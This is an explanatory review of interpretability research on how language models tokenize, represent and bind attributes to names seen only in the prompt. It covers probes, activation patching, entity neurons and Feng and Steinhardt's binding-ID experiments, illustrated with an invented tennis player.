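# How Language Models Represent New Names That Appear Only in the Prompt

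## What it means for a name to be new to a model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. During training, it learns facts about the people, places and products mentioned in that writing. This *stored knowledge* is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. In everyday use, prompts also contain names that the training never covered, such as those of a private person in an email, a company's internal project or a drug announced last week. The model's only information about such an *entity* (a particular person, place, organisation, work or thing) comes from the prompt. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have begun to work out how models represent these names, how they attach *attributes* such as a home city or a profession to them,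 and whether a model's internal state marks a name as unfamiliar.

Take a prompt about an invented tennis player:

> Mirel Tovashky is a tennis player who lives in Lyon. Her coach, Alice, lives in Porto. Which city does Mirel Tovashky live in? In which year did Mirel Tovashky turn professional?

The prompt contains the answer to the first question. A careful reader can reply "Lyon" without having heard of Tovashky. "Porto" would be wrong because it is her coach's city, and declining to answer because the name is unknown would be needlessly cautious. The second question has no answer in the prompt or anywhere else, so a careful reader abstains, which means declining for lack of knowledge. Any year offered instead is a fabrication, however plausible. The name is equally unfamiliar in both questions, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine whether a model should answer.

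### Five ways for a name to be new

In the plainest sense, a name is new to a model if it never occurred in the model's training data. Tovashky is meant to be such a name, but names of real things can be new too. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) tested models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Even these titles may have appeared in the training data, because a song title can be a phrase that somebody had already written, and Ferrando and colleagues allow for some overlap.

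Proving that a name is absent from a model's training text is hard because most developers do not publish that text. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled more than 60,000 made-up terms and names and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents. Of the 23 models they tested, they identify OLMo-7B as the one trained on Dolma. For a model trained on other text, a name's absence from Dolma is good evidence, but not proof, that the name is also absent from that model's training text.

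A *rare* name occurred in training, but seldom. Jung and Gonen call a name rare at 15 matches or fewer and common at 500 or more. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) describes a similar search for people's names that were mostly missing from an open training corpus. A program counted every occurrence of each candidate, and filtering by hand left 156 names. The names of lower-league athletes are typical examples of rare names. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used Polish lower-league athletes, along with small villages and minor authors, as real entities that the tested models almost certainly could not describe.

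A name can be familiar to a model even if its bearer never existed. Sherlock Holmes never lived, but his name appears throughout the books and web pages that models learn from. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) accordingly lists Holmes and Narnia beside Marie Curie and Mount Everest, and *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) divides statements with no real-world truth value into familiar ones about fiction and unfamiliar ones about synthetic entities. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test in which the model is asked whether an entity is real or fictional, the answer is started with "It is", and the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word are compared. This measures whether the model judges the entity to be real, and a model may well get Narnia right because the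 name is familiar. Researchers can also wrongly assume that something doesn't exist. When Jung and Gonen checked some of their supposedly nonexistent items by web search, the search flagged 4.6% as existing.

A name can also be new only in the sense that the text has not used it yet. "Mirel Tovashky" is new in the opening sentence of the prompt but no longer new in the first question, though the model's training has not changed. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* explains the linguist Ellen Prince's terms for this difference. An entity that is new to the discourse may be new or old to the hearer, depending on whether the hearer already knows of it. Once mentioned, it is old to both. Serena Williams, at the start of an article, is new to the discourse but already known to most hearers. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, tested whether models keep track of such introductions.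 After "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" there are two dogs, so a continuation about "the dog" fits badly. Models of that time, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, had trouble with this unless the text said explicitly that the dogs were distinct.

Finally, a common name can have a *new bearer*. The name Alice appears many times in every model's training data, but none of that data is about Alice the coach. Famous names are more difficult. If a prompt describes a plumber called Michael Jordan, the facts in the prompt conflict with the large amount of information the model has stored about the basketball player.

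The table shows how freely these conditions combine.

| Name in a prompt | Name in the training text | Bearer in the training text | Bearer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serena Williams | common | well covered | yes |
| A lower-league Polish athlete | rare | barely covered | yes |
| A song released after training ended | presumably absent | not covered | yes |
| Sherlock Holmes | common | well covered, as fiction | no |
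| Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player | made of ordinary words | not covered | no |
| Mirel Tovashky | presumably absent | not covered | no |
| Michael Jordan, a plumber | common | not covered | perhaps |

The table has no column for first mention because first mention describes a position in a text rather than the name itself. Every name in the table has a first mention in any text where it appears.

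Studies use different criteria to classify entities as "unknown" to a model. Brzezinka used fame, and Jung and Gonen used how often an entity appears in a corpus. Ferrando and colleagues used the model's performance. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model may correctly guess an attribute of an entity that was not in its training data, or fail on the tested attributes of an entity it knows. *Familiarity* is the degree to which a model's internal state marks a name as one that appeared in training, which is different from all three criteria.

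### From letters to vectors

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are fragments from a fixed list. Common words and names usually get a token of their own, while "Tovashky" might be split into "T", "ov", "ash" and "ky". Different tokenizers can split the same name differently. In Brzezinka's study, the same Polish athletes' names took between 2 and 8 tokens under one tokenizer and between 4 and 11 under another.

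Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of *layers*, 32 to 60 of them in Brzezinka's models. No layer replaces the vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field, each layer adds to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention, and m(ℓ) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately and often supplies stored facts. Researchers call the running total h the *residual stream* and its values at a given moment *activations*.

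*Attention* is the part that moves information between tokens. It compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each position it can draw on, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight. This lets information from the earlier fragments of "Tovashky" reach the last one. In models that generate text, attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones, so the activations at the first mention of Tovashky cannot contain information about Lyon, which comes later in the sentence. The model can combine the two only at the token "Lyon" or after it.

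Most experiments on *binding*, the internal link that connects Lyon to Tovashky and Porto to Alice, use names that the model does not have to assemble from several tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts in which people such as Alice and Bob live in the capitals of various countries, and chose only single-token names. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used Ann, Pete, Tim and Joe in their examples. The choice is sensible because a one-token name occupies one obvious position that an experimenter can manipulate, and the weights cannot already hold the pairing, which is new in every prompt. But the model already knows these names, so separate evidence is needed on whether the results hold for a name like Tovashky, which the model must first assemble from fragments that mean little separately.

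### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To look for Tovashky's home city, they would run a model on many prompts of the same form, record the residual stream at a chosen token and layer, and train the probe to predict the city from the recorded values. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes a weighted sum of these values for each possible city and picks the city with the highest sum. If it predicts accurately on prompts outside its training set, the city can be read from the activations at that token and layer.

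For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a name is invented, a common measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case, say Tovashky, higher than a random negative one, say Serena Williams. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC is hard to interpret without a baseline. Brzezinka found that token count alone distinguished invented athletes from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.68 under one tokenizer and 0.61 under the other, because the invented names were slightly longer. A probe that scored 0.68 on those names might therefore have learned only their length, though Brzezinka's own probes reached 0.99 or more.

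A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, and researchers work out what it stands for from the text on which it is active. Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Wilson Brown", and another that was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James".

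*Activation patching* changes activations to find out what they cause. With the tennis player it would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, where Tovashky lives in Lyon, and keep the activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs only in the city, say Oslo.
3. Repeat the first run, but put the activations from the second run in place of the original ones at the city token.
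4. Ask where Tovashky lives and measure how far the answer shifts from Lyon towards Oslo.

Researchers usually measure the effect by taking the gap between the model's scores for "Lyon" and "Oslo" in the original run and subtracting the same gap in the patched run. A large difference means the activations at that token help determine the answer. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped activations this way between prompts about different people and countries, the model's answer about a person changed to match the country they had swapped in.

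*Steering* adds a chosen direction v to the residual stream, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. It needs no second prompt. The direction may come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder latent, or the average difference in activations between two groups of prompts. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the latent for known names, a model that had declined to answer about Wilson Brown made up an answer.

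### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, as length does with invented names. Later layers may never use the information. And a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by fitting noise. One safeguard against fitting noise is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels as well, and count only how much better it does on the real ones.

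Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found that models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the correct answer is present in their activations. Their prompts paired eight nouns with eight action words, inserted 64 random tokens, and then asked for the word that went with one of the nouns. They tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. On the trials each model got wrong, a linear probe of its activations still picked out the correct word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. When the researchers kept the list the same but asked about a different noun, the probe's output tended to change to match, which suggests that the probe was not just detecting which words the prompt contained.

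Only an intervention could show whether that information can affect the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered the residual stream away from the word the model had given and towards the word the probe had read. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models on a six-pair variant of the task. Random pushes of the same size corrected few of the errors. The results varied considerably between models. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even a push towards the correct word corrected only 18% of the errors, which suggests that this model produces its answer largely through some other mechanism.

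Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that steering may move several features at once, so a change in behaviour is evidence of influence but doesn't fully explain the mechanism. A null result is even weaker evidence, because models often carry the same information in more than one place. If a researcher erased the home city from the activations at Tovashky's name in the question and the model still answered "Lyon", it might have retrieved the answer from the token "Lyon" itself.

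## How a string of word fragments becomes one name

The fragments of "Tovashky" ("T", "ov", "ash" and "ky") enter the model separately, each with the same vector it would have in any other word. In the first few layers, attention carries information from the earlier fragments to "ky", and the MLPs combine it with the information already there. In later layers, the whole name is represented mainly at the position of "ky". Researchers worked out this sequence mostly with real words and names from the models' training data, so applying it to an invented name requires some extrapolation.

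### Gathering the fragments on the last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, processes English words of several tokens. In a two-token word, the last token attends strongly to the token before it in the first two or three layers, but attends to it little after that. To test whether the last token had come to represent the whole word, they took its vector from each layer in turn and prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the vector in place of the word. With vectors from the best layers, 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of the words, the model could not reproduce the word using the vector from any layer.

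Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon" that the model learned in training. In one test, they split single-token words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix, then removed the few MLP updates that carried the whole word. The share of words they could read from the last token fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates made little difference. If assembly depends on a lexicon, an invented name is a problem because the lexicon has no entry for it.

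*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives a more detailed account that leaves more room for new names. Busigin and Pinter also split single-token words artificially and compared the model's state after the fragments with its state after the intact word. "Po" plus "or" produces a state close to that of "poor", but "err" plus "or" does not closely match "error". Both splits end in the same fragment, so any difference at that fragment must come from the earlier one. In the second layer of Llama 2 7B, they replaced the attention output at "or" in the "err" run with the output from the "po" run, and the final state shifted towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap to a normal, successful run. For pairs that share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output closed 1% of the gap and replacing the MLP output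 closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment.

Busigin and Pinter then scaled the MLP output up and down. The quality of the assembled word changed smoothly, with no threshold, which they take as evidence against a simple lookup. A process that blends whatever fragments it receives would also produce some vector for "Tovashky". But they tested only familiar words, and the smooth change doesn't show how the process handles a combination that never occurred in training. They also say their method cannot cover names that always take several tokens, because these have no single-token version to compare against.

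Models need more layers to combine the fragments of longer words. In Llama 2 7B, the last position held most of the necessary information by layer 2 (counting from zero) for words of two fragments and by layer 6 for words of six. The middle fragments pass information from the first fragment towards the last. If names follow the same pattern, the model would combine the fragments of "Tovashky" within about the first fifth of its layers. Busigin and Pinter found that the fragments played the same roles in all twelve models they tested, although the number of layers depended on how a model encodes token positions.

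A model can also fail to combine fragments into one word. When researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model's most likely continuations included "raft", as if "d" had started the new word "draft". A probe on the early layers of Llama 2 7B separated the most successful splits from the least successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences.

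Kaplan and colleagues came closest to testing invented names with an experiment on nonwords, which they made by shuffling the fragments of 10,000 real words while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last token's vector in layer 13. Using the second-to-last token, it managed only 61%, so most of the difference appears once the word is complete. Nonwords that looked more like plausible English gave a similar pattern. The last token's vector therefore differs recognisably between invented strings and real words, but the experiment did not test how well that vector represents an invented string as a single unit.

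### Why studies measure at the last token

Since no token receives information from later ones, "ky" is the first position that can represent the whole name. A measurement at "ov" could capture at most "Mirel Tov". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last position of multi-token words and of names such as "Neil Young" loses information about the individual tokens. One would expect this if the model were replacing a sequence of fragments with a single item.

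The early layers also contain information about where a name begins and ends. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a probe with fewer than 300,000 parameters to find mentions of entities by measuring how well the activations of different tokens match. It found about 93% of the mentions that human annotators had marked across 13 datasets, but only 42% on one dataset with different rules for what counts as a mention. The probe also uses the token after the name, which helps because the activations at "ky" don't depend on the next token, which could be another fragment of the name.

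### Recovering a name from one vector

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of a name its last token's vector holds by having models write out the name from that vector. They took names from news text, most of them two or three tokens long, and extracted the vector at a chosen layer. They then fed it back into the model with a second vector, which they had trained to act as an instruction to produce the name. They ran the test both with these two vectors alone and with the addition of the original text, from which the model could copy the name.

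Without the text, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reached 93% with the text. In a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary three-token sequences, and the results dropped to 9% without the text and 19% with it. Models therefore handle names differently from other text, even when they only have to copy it.

The model wrongly produced "Carlo Mazzone" from the vector for "Roberto Mancini", "Changsha" from the vector for "Wenchang", and "Mark Calwell" from the vector for "Michael Cornwell". In these cases the vector seems to have preserved the kind of name, and perhaps some of its sound, but not the exact spelling. How often a name occurred in the Pile, a large open training corpus, mattered more than how many tokens it had.

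Morand and colleagues conclude that models can represent entities "including those unseen during training". The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests, because the names they tested belonged to real people, places and organisations, which they sorted by frequency in the Pile. Good results on rare names make it likely that a model could also copy an invented name like "Tovashky" from a prompt. But the model has no memory of invented names or of the control sequences, and the experiment does not show whether an invented name would be more like a rare name or more like a control sequence.

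Morand and colleagues could train a single vector to make the model produce almost any name, so a vector's limited size does not explain the missing spelling. Models probably don't store the full spelling because the fragments remain in the prompt, where attention can fetch them. A researcher who measures only at "ky" may therefore miss information about the name that the model can still use.

Averaging the vectors of all the fragments improved the reconstruction. Even before the first layer, where each vector contains no information about its neighbours, the average allowed exact reconstruction of 51% of names, compared with 33% for the last token alone. The average sometimes produced the fragments in the wrong order, such as "YALIT" for "ITALY". It also made related facts, such as the country of a landmark, harder to recover, so the last token still looks like the better choice for studying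 an entity's attributes.

### Different mentions of the same entity

A text may call the same woman "Mirel Tovashky", "Tovashky" and "Mirel", and may also mention another person called Mirel. A useful representation would keep mentions of one person close together and mentions of different people apart. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well five models do this, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama and Mistral.

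Sakata and colleagues drew a cluster around the average vector of each entity's mentions and measured its purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of mentions in the cluster that refer to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. The two combine into a score that reaches 1 when the cluster contains all of the entity's mentions and no others. The researchers presented each sentence twice and took the vector from the mention's last token in the second copy, so that it could reflect the whole sentence.

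The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on names that several entities share, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several differently spelled names. Both results beat baselines that used only the surface form of the name. In Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. Separation was best about a fifth of the way through the models, soon after they combine the name's fragments. It was much weaker when two names for the same entity had little in common. The basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5.

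These scores describe a selected part of the activations. Because even random vectors score almost perfectly in thousands of dimensions, Sakata and colleagues first reduced each vector to 20 dimensions, chosen to separate the labelled entities. The result means that a small part of the activations carries entity identity, which may not be what the activations mainly represent.

All the entities were real, and each had at least five mentions in the data. This matters most when one entity has different names. A model may have learned in training that "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team, but it can only work out from the prompt that "Mirel" and "Tovashky" are the same player. The result for shared names carries over more easily to new names, because context separates the two Georgias, but Sakata and colleagues did not test it on people described only in the prompt.

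### Neurons that respond to a familiar entity

A well-known name has something that a novel one lacks. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one particular entity, which they call *entity cells*. They chose 200 popular entities, among them countries, cities and famous people, and wrote several prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded every MLP neuron and compared its activation with its usual level on unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

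S = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

so that a neuron scored highly if it was both strongly and consistently active for that entity. The top neuron became the candidate cell.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six. To test whether the model used these neurons, Yona and colleagues reversed a neuron's activation and measured how well the model could still recall facts about the entity. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.123 for Obama, but only from 1.0 to 0.996 for Trump. For 131 of the 200 candidates, suppressing the neuron damaged recall of its own entity without disrupting the model generally.

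In the reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and then activated one entity's cell. For questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its five most likely next words 63.3% of the time. With no cell activated, or with another entity's cell activated, the figure was 1.8%. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, so 63.3% may be somewhat too high. The Obama cell also stayed the top neuron for most misspellings and variants of the name, which suggests that it responds to the person rather than to a particular string of letters.

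The causal effects were strongest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models, and reliable entity cells were more common for more popular entities. For Tovashky, by contrast, training has given a model no facts for a neuron to retrieve, so any useful representation must come from the fragments and the prompt. Yona and colleagues used unseen names only as a baseline for the recall score and did not examine which neurons respond to them. Entity cells differ from the known-name latent of Ferrando and colleagues, which is active for many people.

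### How the prompt can reshape a representation

Even if the weights hold no information about a name, its representation can change as the model processes more text about it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied such changes with familiar words in unfamiliar roles. They placed 16 words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid and generated a long sequence by moving from each word to a random neighbour. The model was given only the sequence and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

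After enough steps, the average vectors of the words in Llama 3.1 8B formed a grid of their own, with neighbours close together. Park and colleagues measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σ A(i,j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the average vector of word i and A(i,j) is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 for other pairs. A low value means that neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues inferred that the new arrangement allows the model to do the task.

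Old meanings remained alongside the new ones. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest directions in the activations still showed the normal order from Monday to Sunday, and the next two showed the scrambled order. The model still followed the scrambled order well once it had seen enough of the sequence. This is more like the case of a plumber called Michael Jordan than that of Tovashky, whose name has no earlier meaning to compete with the new one.

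A simpler process may account for much of this. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply to Park and colleagues, points to a known mechanism in which the model predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. The mechanism uses two types of attention head, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. One type copies information from the previous token, and the other finds what followed the current token before. Switching off 32 heads of the second type cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Switching off 32 heads of the first type cut accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

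The reply also shows how a grid could arise as a side effect of copying. The previous word in the sequence is always a neighbour, so copying from it makes neighbours' vectors more alike. Taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce a grid. This toy model leaves out most of the network and does not explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the sequence. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed sequences from two graphs and found both structures in the activations at once, in separate directions. Patching late-layer activations from one run into another almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. They conclude that copying and real inference of structure operate in parallel, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

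A new arrangement in the activations has limited value if the model can't use it later. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the geometry in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models continued the sequence well when they could do so immediately. They did much worse when the sequence was in a user's message and a few tokens came between it and their answer, although the geometry was just as clear. In a second task, the models had to apply a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" to a new word, and the best results on the four-by-four grid were around 40%. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%.

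None of these experiments used new names, and all of them used hundreds of words of repetitive text rather than a few sentences of description. But they show that a word's vector can take on information from the prompt that the model didn't learn about that word in training, so the same is plausible for a name. The comparison with listed coordinates is encouraging for everyday prompts, because a sentence like "Mirel Tovashky is a tennis player who lives in Lyon" states its facts outright, and the model doesn't have to infer them from a pattern. The model still has to connect Lyon to Tovashky rather than to someone else in the prompt, such as her coach.

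## How a property is attached to the right name

Suppose a user tells a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model needs some record that Thailand goes with Bob and France with Alice. Tracking which property belongs to which thing is called the *binding problem*. It arises whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind, such as a tennis player and her coach. Psychologists study the same problem in people, who can easily tell which colour belongs to which shape.

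### Why a list of features is not enough

A model has to represent which country goes with which person, because a list of everything the prompt mentions (Alice, Bob, France, Thailand, living in a capital) doesn't determine the answer. If the two countries change places, the list stays the same, but the correct answer changes from Bangkok to Paris. The problem gets worse in longer texts, because the same list fits all n! ways to pair n people with n countries, which is 2 ways for two people and 5,040 for seven.

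CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that matching ones lie close together. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that it tends to treat inputs as unordered sets of concepts. Such a model easily confuses a red square beside a blue circle with a blue square beside a red circle, an example from Assouel, Campbell and Webb's *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), because both contain the same colours and shapes. Probes can still recover the pairing of colour and shape from the image vector or the text vector separately, as Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh note in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026). They think CLIP's image and text encoders probably never learned a shared way of encoding it. A model must therefore record the pairing in a form that its later steps can use.

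### Why the link is in the activations

A model must answer "Bangkok" to the prompt above and "Paris" when the countries are exchanged. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from its activations.

The weights still supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which the prompt never mentions, and the general procedure for linking people to places. The model only has to form the specific links, between Bob and Thailand or between Tovashky and Lyon, from the prompt.

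### The binding-ID account

Feng and Steinhardt proposed the account from which most later work on binding in language models starts. In their account, the model works in four steps:

1. For each pair of an entity and an attribute, it forms an abstract label, the *binding ID*, which does not depend on who or what is in the pair. The first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1.
2. At the entity's token, the activations hold both the entity and the ID.
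3. At the attribute's token, they hold both the attribute and the same ID.
4. When a question names an entity, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches.

The IDs work like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket. The number has nothing to do with the coat or its owner, and it only has to match. Feng and Steinhardt further proposed that the model attaches an ID by simple addition:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

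Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here Γ_E(e, k) is the activation at the token of entity e in pair k. It is the sum of a content vector f_E(e), which identifies the entity, and an ID vector b_E(k), which identifies the pair. The second line describes the attribute in the same way. The two ID vectors of a pair, b_E(k) and b_A(k), can differ as long as the model treats them as a match.

The first formula leaves out the attribute, which comes after "Alice" in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) that an early token can still hold an address that a later token associates with the attribute. The "Alice" token may therefore still play a part in binding even if a probe fails to find France there.

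The ID also does not depend on the entity's content. If the account is right, the model should attach an ID to a content vector assembled from the fragments of "Tovashky" as easily as to the vector for "Alice". Feng and Steinhardt used familiar names in their experiments, so they did not test this prediction on unseen ones.

### Two predictions

The account makes two predictions that can be tested by changing activations. The first, which Feng and Steinhardt call *factorizability*, is that the activations at each entity or attribute hold only that item and its ID, so replacing them should change that item and nothing else. To test this, they patched activations between two runs of LLaMA 30B on prompts about different people and countries. They froze all later activations in the prompt so that the change could not spread to them before the question.

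Replacing the country in the first pair changed the answer about Alice but not about Bob. When both the name and the country were replaced, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about Alice, whose name had been replaced, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the possible answers. The researchers also had to replace the activations at the token after each name, because some of the binding information was there.

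The model assigned the replacement country to Alice, even though it came from a sentence about somebody else. This is expected if the two prompts used the same ID for their first pair. It also counts against a simpler mechanism in which the activations at "France" contain the name "Alice" itself, because the replacement country should then have stayed attached to the other person.

The other prediction, *position independence*, is that the model should match IDs wherever the tokens are. The models in the study encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. They gradually moved the activations for the two people until they had swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, though they would have switched if the link depended on position.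 When Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations for the countries, whichever country appeared later became somewhat more likely, no matter whom the question was about. They therefore interpret this small effect as a general bias towards later text.

### Exchanging the IDs

The additive formula allows a more exact test. If an ID is a vector added to the content, then adding the difference between two IDs should turn one into the other and leave the content alone. For the attributes, this difference is

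Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

An activation contains only the sum of content and ID, so nobody can read off b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, but averaging gives an estimate of their difference. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted activations at the first country from activations at the second and averaged the results over 500 samples. Since any country may appear in either place, the content cancels out and the difference between the IDs remains.

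A small example with two-dimensional vectors shows what happens next. The numbers are invented, and real activations have thousands of dimensions. Let France be (5, 1), Thailand (1, 4), ID 0 (0.5, 0.5) and ID 1 (1, −1). The activations at the two countries are then:

- France with ID 0: (5, 1) + (0.5, 0.5) = (5.5, 1.5)
- Thailand with ID 1: (1, 4) + (1, −1) = (2, 3)

The difference Δ is (1, −1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −1.5). Now add Δ at France and subtract it at Thailand:

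- (5.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −1.5) = (6, 0), which is France with ID 1
- (2, 3) − (0.5, −1.5) = (1.5, 4.5), which is Thailand with ID 0

Alice still has ID 0, so a question about her now leads to Thailand and the answer "Bangkok", even though the text of the prompt has not changed. A question about Bob, who has ID 1, now leads to France and "Paris".

Swapping the two people's IDs instead should have the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries' IDs should restore the original answers, because Alice and France would then share ID 1. The table gives LLaMA 30B's accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it matches the original text.

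| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' IDs exchanged | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People's IDs exchanged | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both exchanged | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors at the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors at the people | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors at both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The measure compares only the model's scores for the two answers, after correcting for how high each one usually scores. A model choosing at random would therefore get about 0.5. An accuracy near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's city. The random vectors had the same length as the real differences, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect. This is a fairly weak control, since most random directions in such a large space probably have little effect on the answer.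 The recovery after both exchanges is more convincing, because two changes that merely damaged the activations would not cancel out.

The model also uses the altered links in further reasoning. In one task, the question included the facts that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust. It then asked for the colour liked by Elizabeth, who lives in the capital of France. LLaMA 65B answered with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.79. Swapping either the countries' IDs or the people's IDs reduced this to between 0.24 and 0.28, roughly what we would expect if the model answered as if the story were reversed and made the same number of mistakes. Swapping both brought accuracy back to between 0.71 and 0.77.

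### A continuous space of IDs

Feng and Steinhardt tested in LLaMA 13B whether IDs are separate symbols, like letters, in which case a vector halfway between two of them would mean nothing. They removed the difference between the two IDs from a prompt with two people, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then gave the two person-place pairs new ID vectors, made by combining, in various proportions, the ID differences from prompts with three people.

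The model again answered accurately with many of these artificial IDs, even vectors well outside the range of the IDs it had produced itself, as long as the vectors for the two pairs were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. The IDs therefore behave like points in a continuous space.

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare ID vectors, since attention scores measure how well two vectors match. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) later examined this comparison directly in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, they identified small subspaces of the queries and keys that carry binding information. An attention score rises when the query and key match within one of these subspaces.

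### IDs from other tasks

The model also seems to use much the same IDs for different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt took prompts with three people and three countries and replaced the ID differences with ones measured on another task. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the original task, 0.80 with IDs from sentences about which fruit or other food each person likes, and 0.71 with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes. Zero vectors and random vectors gave 0.30 and 0.31, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing among three answers.

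The most informative source of IDs was a task with sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". These IDs gave an accuracy of 0.87, almost as high as the original IDs. Both names come before either country in these sentences, so the IDs cannot merely mark which words share a sentence or clause.

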